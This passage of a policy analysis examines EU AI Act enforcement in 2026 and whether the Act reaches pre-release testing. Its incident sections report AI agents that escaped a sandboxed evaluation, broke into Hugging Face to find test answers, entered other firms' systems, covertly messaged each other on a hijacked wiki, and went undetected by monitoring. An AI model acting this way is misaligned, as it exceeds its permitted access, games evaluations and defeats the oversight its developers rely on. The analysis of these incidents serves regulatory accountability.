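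Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers from outside the EU, described the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He thought their title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. Until August he had found the Office very cooperative. Now it expected developers to have worked out whether their model was general-purpose and whether it carried systemic risk. It also expected them to have written their documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

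Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes security requests to selected advanced developers and separate copyright requests to more than 30 companies. That fits Mätzler's account if most companies answered questions about the basic duties and only a few answered questions about their safety work. The copyright requests covered the summary of training content that companies must publish. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had already reported that the leading companies' disclosures remained vague. Anyone will be able to check whether companies improve these summaries after the Office's questions.

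The Commission described the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A request obliges a company to explain itself but does not establish that it did anything wrong.

After the summer's security incidents, the Commission's language became much harsher. On 11 September Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. The Commission can easily make such a threat, but it would be harder for it to do nothing afterwards.

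In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about those incidents. It had found the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This matches the sequence the Commission had described in advance, in which it would try dialogue first and use formal powers if that failed.

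The Office had announced no further steps by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine. It may have tested models without saying so, since companies can still give it access voluntarily.

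### Who can report a company

The AI Office is small and depends on others to tell it where to look. The EU learned of OpenAI's incident from the company itself, though accounts differ on how. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead members on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, and he called for the Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai). Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

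The Office now has three channels through which others can report a possible breach:

- The whistleblower tool is for people who work with a provider. They should hear what the Office has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.
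- The complaint tool is open to any person or organisation, in any official EU language, but not anonymously. It covers only AI systems that the Office supervises directly, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains in its guidance.
- A third channel lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain about the model's developer. They have to email a signed form, show that they qualify and give reasons, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

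A researcher outside the industry who suspects a developer skipped its risk assessment fits none of these. The complaint tool covers products such as chatbots, but the duties in Article 55 apply to the underlying model. The researcher can still write to the Office or try to persuade the scientific panel to raise an alert, but the Office has no formal procedure for handling such letters.

Whistleblowers probably matter most. The Act's most demanding duties concern evaluations and decisions inside the company, and an employee can see whether the company did what it reported. The whistleblower tool will help only if employees of American companies trust a European authority to protect them, but EU law cannot stop an employer in California from dismissing someone there.

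### What happened with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the best guide to how quickly the Commission might move, because its enforcement follows the same steps as the AI Act's. The Commission asks for information, may then open formal proceedings, and can impose a fine if it establishes a breach. DW described this process when the Commission questioned Snapchat, YouTube, Apple and Google about protecting children.

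| | Digital Services Act, largest platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Duties began | August 2023 | August 2025 |
| Commission could enforce them | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal requests for information | October 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | None by early December 2026 |
| First preliminary findings of a breach | July 2024, against X | None |
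| First fine | December 2025, €120 million for X | None |

The Digital Services Act team took about seven weeks to send its first requests and opened its first formal case within four months. The AI Office sent its first requests in less time. At the Digital Services Act team's pace, the AI Office would have opened its first formal case in late November 2026, so opening one in December or January would be only slightly slower.

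The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, on X, in December 2025, 27 months after the act began to apply to the largest platforms. If the AI Office took as long from August 2026, when its enforcement powers began, it would impose its first fine in about November 2028. The absence of fines in December 2026 therefore doesn't prove that the AI Office won't enforce the rules, since the Commission hadn't fined anyone under the Digital Services Act at the same stage, in December 2023.

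Christoph argues that platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission opening cases, well before any fine. He gives no example of a platform that changed its conduct for this reason, so the claim is plausible but not established. He also points out that the Digital Services Act team had more staff and years of experience with competition law.

The cases also differ in how easily officials can find evidence. The fine for X concerned its paid verification badges, its public database of advertisements and researchers' access to its data, all of which outsiders could examine. The AI Act's closest equivalent is the public summary of training content. A company's claim that it properly tested a model for loss of control is much harder to check, and a case about it would need evaluators who understand the tests at least as well as the company. The Office may therefore find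 it easiest to start with the duties that matter least for safety.

### What would settle the question

The forecast that nobody would enforce the rules has already failed if it meant that the Office would leave its powers unused. The Office used Article 91 within three weeks, questioned companies on three continents, and went back to two of them when it was not satisfied. The warnings about staff and hiring were partly right. The Office has grown, but it missed its recruitment target and still has far fewer staff than Voss and Pour Demain thought necessary.

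A stronger forecast, that the Office would never make a frontier developer act against its will, remains unresolved. Formal proceedings by early February 2027 would fit Touzet's timetable for setting the tone, but opening a case is easier than finishing one. It would be stronger evidence against the forecast if the Office evaluated a model under Article 92 after its developer had resisted, or if a company accepted binding commitments specific enough for outsiders to check. A fine for late paperwork would be weaker evidence than either.

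How the Office treats companies that haven't signed the code will also matter. The Commission has said that signatories can expect lighter supervision, so Meta, which didn't sign, should be facing more questions than Google, which did. If it isn't, companies have less reason to sign, and the Office will have to check more of them without the help of the code's commitments.

The 2027 budget is the earliest of these tests with a fixed timetable. If the governments and the Parliament refuse the 38 posts, the safety unit will have about 38 people to assess answers from the companies with the most capable models, carry out any evaluations and defend the Commission's decisions against those companies' lawyers.

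## The 2026 security incidents and models not yet released

Under the AI Act, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the EU market. Before 2026, some lawyers and researchers warned that the Act might therefore miss dangers that arise earlier, while a company is testing a model or using it in-house. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins nine days later.

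### Warnings about internal use

Leading developers use their models internally before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A company's best model is therefore often one that outsiders cannot examine, and its staff may already be using it to write code or help train the next model.

The legal commentators Van Eecke and Regenhardt wrote in 2024 that it was hard to tell when the Act covers research, testing and development. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted them in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* and called the Act's coverage of internal use an "open question". Pistillo contrasted the Act with California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found the same weakness in several frontier AI laws and bills, describing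 it as "scope ambiguity that allows internal systems to evade regulatory obligations".

They forecast that the law would be unclear. None of them predicted a break-in, which would have been a riskier forecast. Pistillo thought the better reading of the Act covered most internal use.

### When a model counts as on the market

Under Article 2, the Act covers AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, when a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of such a model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. On a narrow reading, then, a developer has no obligations for a model until it releases it.

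Under Recital 97, however, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds the model into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this covers most internal use. Staff can't do much with a bare model, so the company connects it to tools and gives it permissions, which makes it part of a system. On this reading, the company puts the system into service once staff start working with it, and the duties for the model then apply.

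The argument has two weak points. Recitals can help a court interpret an article, but they cannot override it. And the Act refers to own use *in the Union*, so a company whose staff use a model only in California may not meet the condition. Pistillo suggests the Act could apply by another route, because it also covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

Recital 97 has an exception for models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose staff use the model to write code for its commercial products would have trouble relying on this exception.

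Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because the Act treats scientific research and research for a product differently, and a general-purpose model seldom has a single purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Here even Pistillo accepts that tests a company runs before it starts using a model are probably outside the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters had in mind tests that a company deliberately runs in the real world, not ones that reach it by accident.

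### What the code asks before release

In the Commission's view, a developer's duties apply throughout a model's life. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, companies must assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle". If a risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead with developing, using or selling the model. In their reports to the AI Office, they must describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

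These commitments do not settle which models the Act covers. A company that plans to release a model in Europe will have to account for the model's development when it does, but if it never releases the model, the duties may never begin. Pistillo therefore separates the two questions.

### The break-ins of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and informed law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents had done it.

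OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products and had confined the agents to an environment without internet access. Apparently without being instructed to, the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

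On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's case involves both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6, which DW reported had gone on sale earlier in July. The Digital SME Alliance pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. But OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, so lawyers can argue either way about whether the Act applies.

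### When the Commission found out

The Digital SME Alliance complained in late July that Europe had responded with "silence". The Commission official quoted by Foo said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, but Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a blog post.

Both statements may be accurate. Companies report incidents to the AI Office, not to members of the Parliament, so Benifei could easily have read about the case before hearing of it from officials. The official's statement also leaves the timing unclear. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI named itself on 21 July. OpenAI could have called the Commission a week before its own announcement or an hour before.

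The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI appears to have published the date of OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot check whether the company met the deadline.

OpenAI itself may also have been slow to discover the incident. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank CEP, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. According to that summary, the company's monitoring did not detect what the agents were doing, and an unrelated outage brought it to light about two months later. A duty to report without undue delay has little effect until the company knows it has something to report.

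### What counts as a serious incident

The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) in November 2025 and stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act's definition of a "serious" incident requires harm, and DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry had criticised many of its terms as vague or undefined. If an agent breaks out of a test but is caught before it does much damage, the incident may not meet the definition, even though regulators would learn more from it than from many accidents that do.

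The same problem is worse in American law. Arnold and Llerena examined the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, where three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under any of these laws. The EU's code is broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches in their own right.

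Two more cases from 2026 show how much the EU definition leaves open to interpretation. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, where they left about 18,000 posts and passed messages to each other for two months. Independent security researchers say that in May OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

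| Incident | Who discovered it | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI identified the cause | Yes, on an unpublished date |
| Anthropic's models enter three companies' systems | Anthropic disclosed it | Anthropic informed the Commission before publication; the form is unclear |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
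| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters, which reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed the filing. He would not say when the incident report arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the case. The Next Web's account is more specific because it rests on a named official's confirmation, but the Commission has not released the incident report.

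Euractiv inferred from the RubyGems and wiki cases that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible for RubyGems, where a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report. The lack of a report doesn't prove a breach, since OpenAI disputes what happened and the Act does not say how severe an incident has to be. In mid-September OpenAI published an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster and revealed further cases of what it calls misalignment, in which models act in ways nobody intended.

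### Whether the Act reaches a test that goes wrong

Lawyers contested the Commission's authority in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considered it a stretch to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped.

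A Commission official gave Euronews a different answer, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument on the wording, because "placing on the market" and "putting into service" both describe something a company decides to do. But the Commission is more convincing on the purpose of the law, because an exemption for testing makes sense only while the test affects nobody else. MLex (2026) reported in September that the escape from a contained test was the situation where it was unclear whether the exemption applied.

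The lawyers also disagree about reporting. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the duty applies to models on the market and OpenAI was testing an unreleased one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The Hugging Face case is easier than most because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Küsters's objection would apply directly to a break-in by an unreleased model alone.

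Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. He draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

### Questions from the Commission and a letter to EU leaders

The AI Office had sent general requests to developers in August. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered, among other topics, whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

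The panel's experts told Virkkunen that the leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

In November the news service Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

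The question about the number of incidents is the most revealing because the Commission still had to put it to the companies three months after the AI Office gained its powers and a year after the reporting duty began.

That month the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to the EU's heads of government. They argued that dangerous AI abilities had grown sharply during 2026 and that AI systems had attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control of them. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also asked for the capacity to check companies' claims and urged the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

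Full enforcement would not close the gap in coverage, because the Office can enforce only existing duties. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the code or in guidance, how developers should report serious incidents during testing. The Commission could do that quickly, but guidance cannot extend the Act to models it leaves out. MLex reported that lawmakers and legal experts were already discussing amending the Act, which would take longer.

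Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, despite the research exemption. This goes further than the official's position in October, because the company would be in breach for how it prepared the test rather than for the escape. OpenAI and Anthropic could challenge this theory in court. They could also object that the break-ins happened before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August.

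### How far the forecast held

The warning that the Act would miss dangers before release was partly right. As critics feared, the Commission says it will not enforce the Act while a company is testing a model. But the two companies still had to answer questions from the AI Office, so the Act did not miss the incidents altogether.

According to the official, the Act applies only once a model has affected the EU market, which is why the Commission asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. On this reading, jurisdiction depends on where the damage occurs, regardless of how reckless the test was. If a model escaped in the same way but hit only companies without European customers, the Commission would have no case, even though the next escape could just as easily reach a hospital in the EU.

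Internal use is a harder problem than testing, and the incidents had little to do with it. A company may use a model for months to write code and train its successor without an accident that would prompt the AI Office to get involved. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would cover much of this use, at least inside the EU, but no court has ruled on that reading.

The reporting duty worked for the most serious known incident and less well for the others. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, though the public cannot tell how promptly. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed the wiki and RubyGems incidents. All three incidents left traces on someone else's computers, but an agent that misbehaves only inside its developer's network leaves no traces that an outsider could find.

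Outsiders can detect a break-in but can rarely explain it. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but only OpenAI could reveal that the agents were its own, that one of the models was unreleased and that the company had turned off the usual filters. Until August 2026, the EU had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. It still relies on their answers, but the Commission can now fine companies for incomplete ones.

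## Whether the EU rules became a global standard

The Commission claims authority over the July 2026 break-ins because they affected the EU market. The Act protects people elsewhere only if developers also follow its rules in other countries, or if other governments write similar ones. From 2022 on, many people forecast that at least one of these would happen, and most of them relied on the same theory.

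### Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that EU rules can change products sold outside Europe without a treaty or a threat. A company that wants to sell in Europe adapts its product to EU rules. If a second version for other countries would cost more than it saves, the company sells the European version everywhere.

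In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gave five conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The EU must have a market so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
- It must have regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and the powers to write rules and enforce them.
- It must want strict rules, since companies only need to follow the strictest ones.
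- The rules must apply to something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
- The product must be costly to split by region.

The last condition matters most in Bradford's account, because it explains why companies follow EU rules worldwide in one field and ignore them abroad in another. Two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in the next, so a merger has to satisfy the strictest authority. In other cases, engineers cannot separate one region's data from the rest, or making a single version in bulk is cheaper. A company may also not want to tell its American customers that Europeans get better protection.

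Scholars call it a de facto effect when companies apply EU rules worldwide and a de jure effect when other governments copy them. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* lists the Act's own reach over foreign companies as a separate effect. An American developer that follows Article 55 because it sells in the EU is obeying a law that applies to it. This supports Bradford's theory only if the developer also follows Article 55 for customers outside the EU.

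The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is the usual example of an EU rule that became a global standard. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) cite a study in which 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users two of the law's main rights, to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. They also count six countries that had already adopted similar rules, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand.

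### The five conditions applied to a frontier model

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 per cent of the world AI market. Leading developers would be reluctant to give that up, although Meta did without European users for Llama 4. But the rest of the market is large enough to pay for a separate, less restricted version of a model, if a developer wants one.

Regulatory capacity is the weakest of the five. The AI Office is short of staff and has had its full powers only since August 2026. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies could ignore badly enforced rules even inside the EU, in which case the rules would not spread abroad. Christoph sees another way for the Office to gain influence. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network of government bodies that is developing shared methods for evaluating and documenting AI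 models. If the EU's rules produce useful information about models, regulators elsewhere can build on it.

The EU's rules are stricter than anyone else's in some respects, which is all the theory requires. When the duties for models began in August 2025, no other jurisdiction had comparable binding duties in force. However, the code of practice lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer that follows the code worldwide applies a European procedure with its own criteria.

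A developer cannot avoid the Act by training its models outside the EU, and European customers cannot easily move elsewhere. But a company can delay a European release without losing much, as several did before the Act's duties began.

The cost of splitting the product depends on the duty. Siegmann and Anderljung assume that a company sells its EU version elsewhere when the following holds, with every amount measured outside the EU:

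sales of the EU version − running costs of EU compliance > sales of a laxer version − costs of meeting local rules − cost of keeping two versions

A company deciding whether to sell a laxer version of its model outside the EU can ignore the one-off cost of complying with EU rules, because it has already paid that to stay in Europe. Suppose the laxer version would bring in an extra $100 million a year, and that running costs and local rules make no difference. If making it requires a second training run for $500 million, the developer would need five years of sales to recover the cost, and models are rarely sold for that long. If it only requires changing a filter for $1 million, the developer will offer the laxer version. Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive case "early forking", because the two versions diverge early in development.

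| What the EU rules ask for | Where the developer does it | Can it limit this to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities, and safety training | On the model, before release | Only by maintaining a second model |
| Respect for copyright opt-outs | While collecting training data | Only by training a second model |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Wherever it stores them | Hardly, since one copy serves everyone |
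| Summary of training content | On a public web page | No, anyone can read it |
| Filters and rules for accounts | In the product | Yes, by the user's location |
| Reports to the AI Office | In documents for one regulator | Yes |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a model | At the point of sale | Yes |

The copyright duty should therefore spread beyond the EU more than most of the Act's other duties. The Act's drafters intended this. Under Recital 106, a developer that sells in the EU should have a policy that respects EU copyright law wherever it trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. This worldwide reach may help explain why xAI refused to sign the code's copyright chapter.

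### The forecasts and their hedges

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. They "tentatively" concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the law, and were most confident about the rules for high-risk products such as medical devices. They expected companies to apply "some" requirements to general-purpose models worldwide, depending on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final Act covered such models at all, and whether compliance required changes as early as pre-training.

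They also thought the governments of China and of countries that trade heavily with the EU were more likely than the United States to copy the rules. They considered a similar US federal law improbable but thought the rules could plausibly spread to some states, "notably California", which had already passed a privacy law similar to the GDPR.

Alex Engler was more sceptical two months earlier, forecasting "a limited Brussels effect" in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He thought makers of robots and medical devices would probably follow the EU's rules everywhere, because their factories rely on long, uniform production runs. A platform like LinkedIn could hardly have separate rules for each region, because it runs on one interconnected network. But he argued that a firm building hiring software for many clients makes a different model for each job or country, so it can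 skip the EU's costly requirements elsewhere.

Engler also thought that foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone. He did not analyse general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft left out, but his reasoning applies to them. A frontier model serves users worldwide from the same weights, so in this respect it is more like LinkedIn than the hiring software.

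EU leaders sounded much more certain. Commission President von der Leyen told the Parliament on 13 September 2023 that the Act "is already a blueprint for the whole world" (*2023 State of the Union Address*), three months before negotiators agreed on the law. The governments were more careful. In May 2024, the Council announced that the Act "can set a global standard" (quoted in Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism*).

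Bradford wrote in a 2023 book that AI "may well be the next frontier" of the Brussels Effect. Crum notes that the book does not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model. In August 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American group, made a testable forecast in *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect*. It expected large American companies to stay in the EU market and generally comply with the Act even when operating in the United States.

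By 2025, many doubted that the Act would become a global standard. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, by Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, found that few governments were copying the Act. Crum thought it too early to measure the effect. He expected governments to learn from one another instead of following Brussels, because the GDPR could build on decades of privacy law, while nobody knows which rules for AI work. Bradford (2025) still saw the American retreat from regulation as an opportunity for Europe to lead, provided it did not abandon its own law "out of appeasement or misplaced fear".

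### What the survey of 2,973 companies found

The most quoted evidence for an effect on companies is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's review of public disclosures by 2,973 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that 47 per cent of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, called this a "global ripple effect".

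The number of companies behind that percentage is small. Only 13 per cent of the sample had a formal framework for governing AI, 53 per cent of those cited the Act, and 47 per cent of those were outside the EU:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 96 non-EU companies, or 3 per cent of the sample, cite the Act. Roughly a third of them are American, and nearly 40 per cent are information technology firms.

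Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but that depends on where they sell, and most large technology firms sell in the EU. A citation also doesn't show that a company has changed its conduct in any country. The foundation described the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based". It found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI had aligned with elements of the code of practice to keep their access to the European market, but a company could do that without changing its conduct outside the EU.

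### Training summaries that anyone can read

The summary of training content is a better test, because a developer cannot show it only to Europeans. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* calls the duty to publish it potentially the biggest gain in transparency from AI developers so far. Copyright holders, privacy authorities and researchers can use the summaries, as can people in countries without such a law.

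A few days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab reviewed developers' public summaries of their training data in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most of the 38 summaries it graded got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Developers often named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used, so readers cannot tell which pages the model was trained on. No developer listed the websites its own crawlers had visited, although the template asks for them.

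The researchers found some of the documents only by accident. OpenAI put its summary on a help page about the AI Act rather than with the model's other documentation. This suggests the company saw the summary as paperwork for the EU, though anyone who finds the page can use it.

Of the Chinese developers, only MiniMax had published a summary. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected the rules to have little effect on Chinese companies because the largest ones mostly did not operate abroad. That reason no longer holds, since by 2026 people all over the world were downloading models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But the researchers found no summaries from either company, even for the European market.

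Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has also required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Developers that publish a summary now may therefore be responding to both the California law and the EU AI Act. xAI sued to block the California law, and had earlier refused to sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code.

### Safety frameworks that came before the code

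The main signatories of the code of practice apply their safety frameworks to their models generally, rather than to separate European versions. This is weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than it seems, because most of the frameworks are older than the EU's requirement. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The final code came out more than a year later.

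The code probably changed some details, such as outside testing and the fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. It also made it harder for signatories to drop their frameworks, because they would now have to answer to the AI Office. But outsiders can rarely tell which tests a company added for Europe. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its existing practices match the code's commitments. The company did not say which practices it would drop if the EU repealed the Act.

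Signatories send their model reports only to the EU's AI Office, and the Act gives an Indian authority, for example, no right to see them. Users in India can still benefit from the tests behind those reports, because the tests cover the same model they use and any flaw the company fixes as a result is fixed for them too.

### Products that reached Europe late

If the Act's rules for models were costly to meet or to apply outside Europe, developers might also delay their products in Europe or sell a different version there. Several well-known products did arrive late. Google's chatbot Bard opened in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain, because Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its iPhone AI features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and released them there the following spring. OpenAI's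 video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, more than two months late.

All of these delays ended before the duties for general-purpose models began. They show that companies will treat Europe separately when an EU law bothers them, but the first two cases involved privacy and competition laws. The opinion article in The Brussels Times also mentions American firms that made special versions for Europe, without naming any.

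After the duties began to apply, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere at the same time, on 7 August 2025, and Meta did the same with the first Muse Spark in April 2026. These two releases suggest that Article 55 has not led the largest developers to keep their main models out of Europe, though they do not rule out smaller differences in features or timing.

The Center for AI Policy was therefore right that large American companies would stay. Its forecast that they would comply generally in the United States partly held. American users get the same tested models and can read the same summaries, but the companies would probably have done most of the safety testing without the Act. The Associated Press suggested in 2023 that companies might find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. This held only for duties that apply to the model itself.

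### Laws in other countries

Canada came closest to copying the Act early on. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have put duties on "high-impact" systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, but CEPA still described it that year as one of two foreign drafts, along with Brazil's, that resembled the EU's.

| Jurisdiction | Date | Training threshold | Duties for the largest models | Evidence of borrowing from the EU |
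|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Model duties since August 2025 | 10^25 operations | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | 10^26, set by decree | Identify and reduce risks over the model's life, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | Some: shared language of risk and transparency |
| California: SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Weak: lawmakers had closer local sources |
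| New York: RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue, after amendment | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Weak: the governor named California as the model |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Passed May 2025 | None | Cooperate with government policy; no fines | None apparent |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the lower house | None fixed | Duties rise with the level of risk | Strong: risk classes close to the Act's |
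| Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Introduced June 2022, lapsed January 2025 | None | Would have covered high-impact systems | Some: a risk-based law, drafted after the EU's proposal |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law by December 2026 | None | Voluntary testing by a state institute | None |

South Korea's law is the only national law in the table that has come into force with binding duties for the largest models. CEPA describes it as much lighter than the EU's. Korean legislators used some of the EU's vocabulary but left out most of what makes the Act costly to break. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry and can choose to seek outside certification. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

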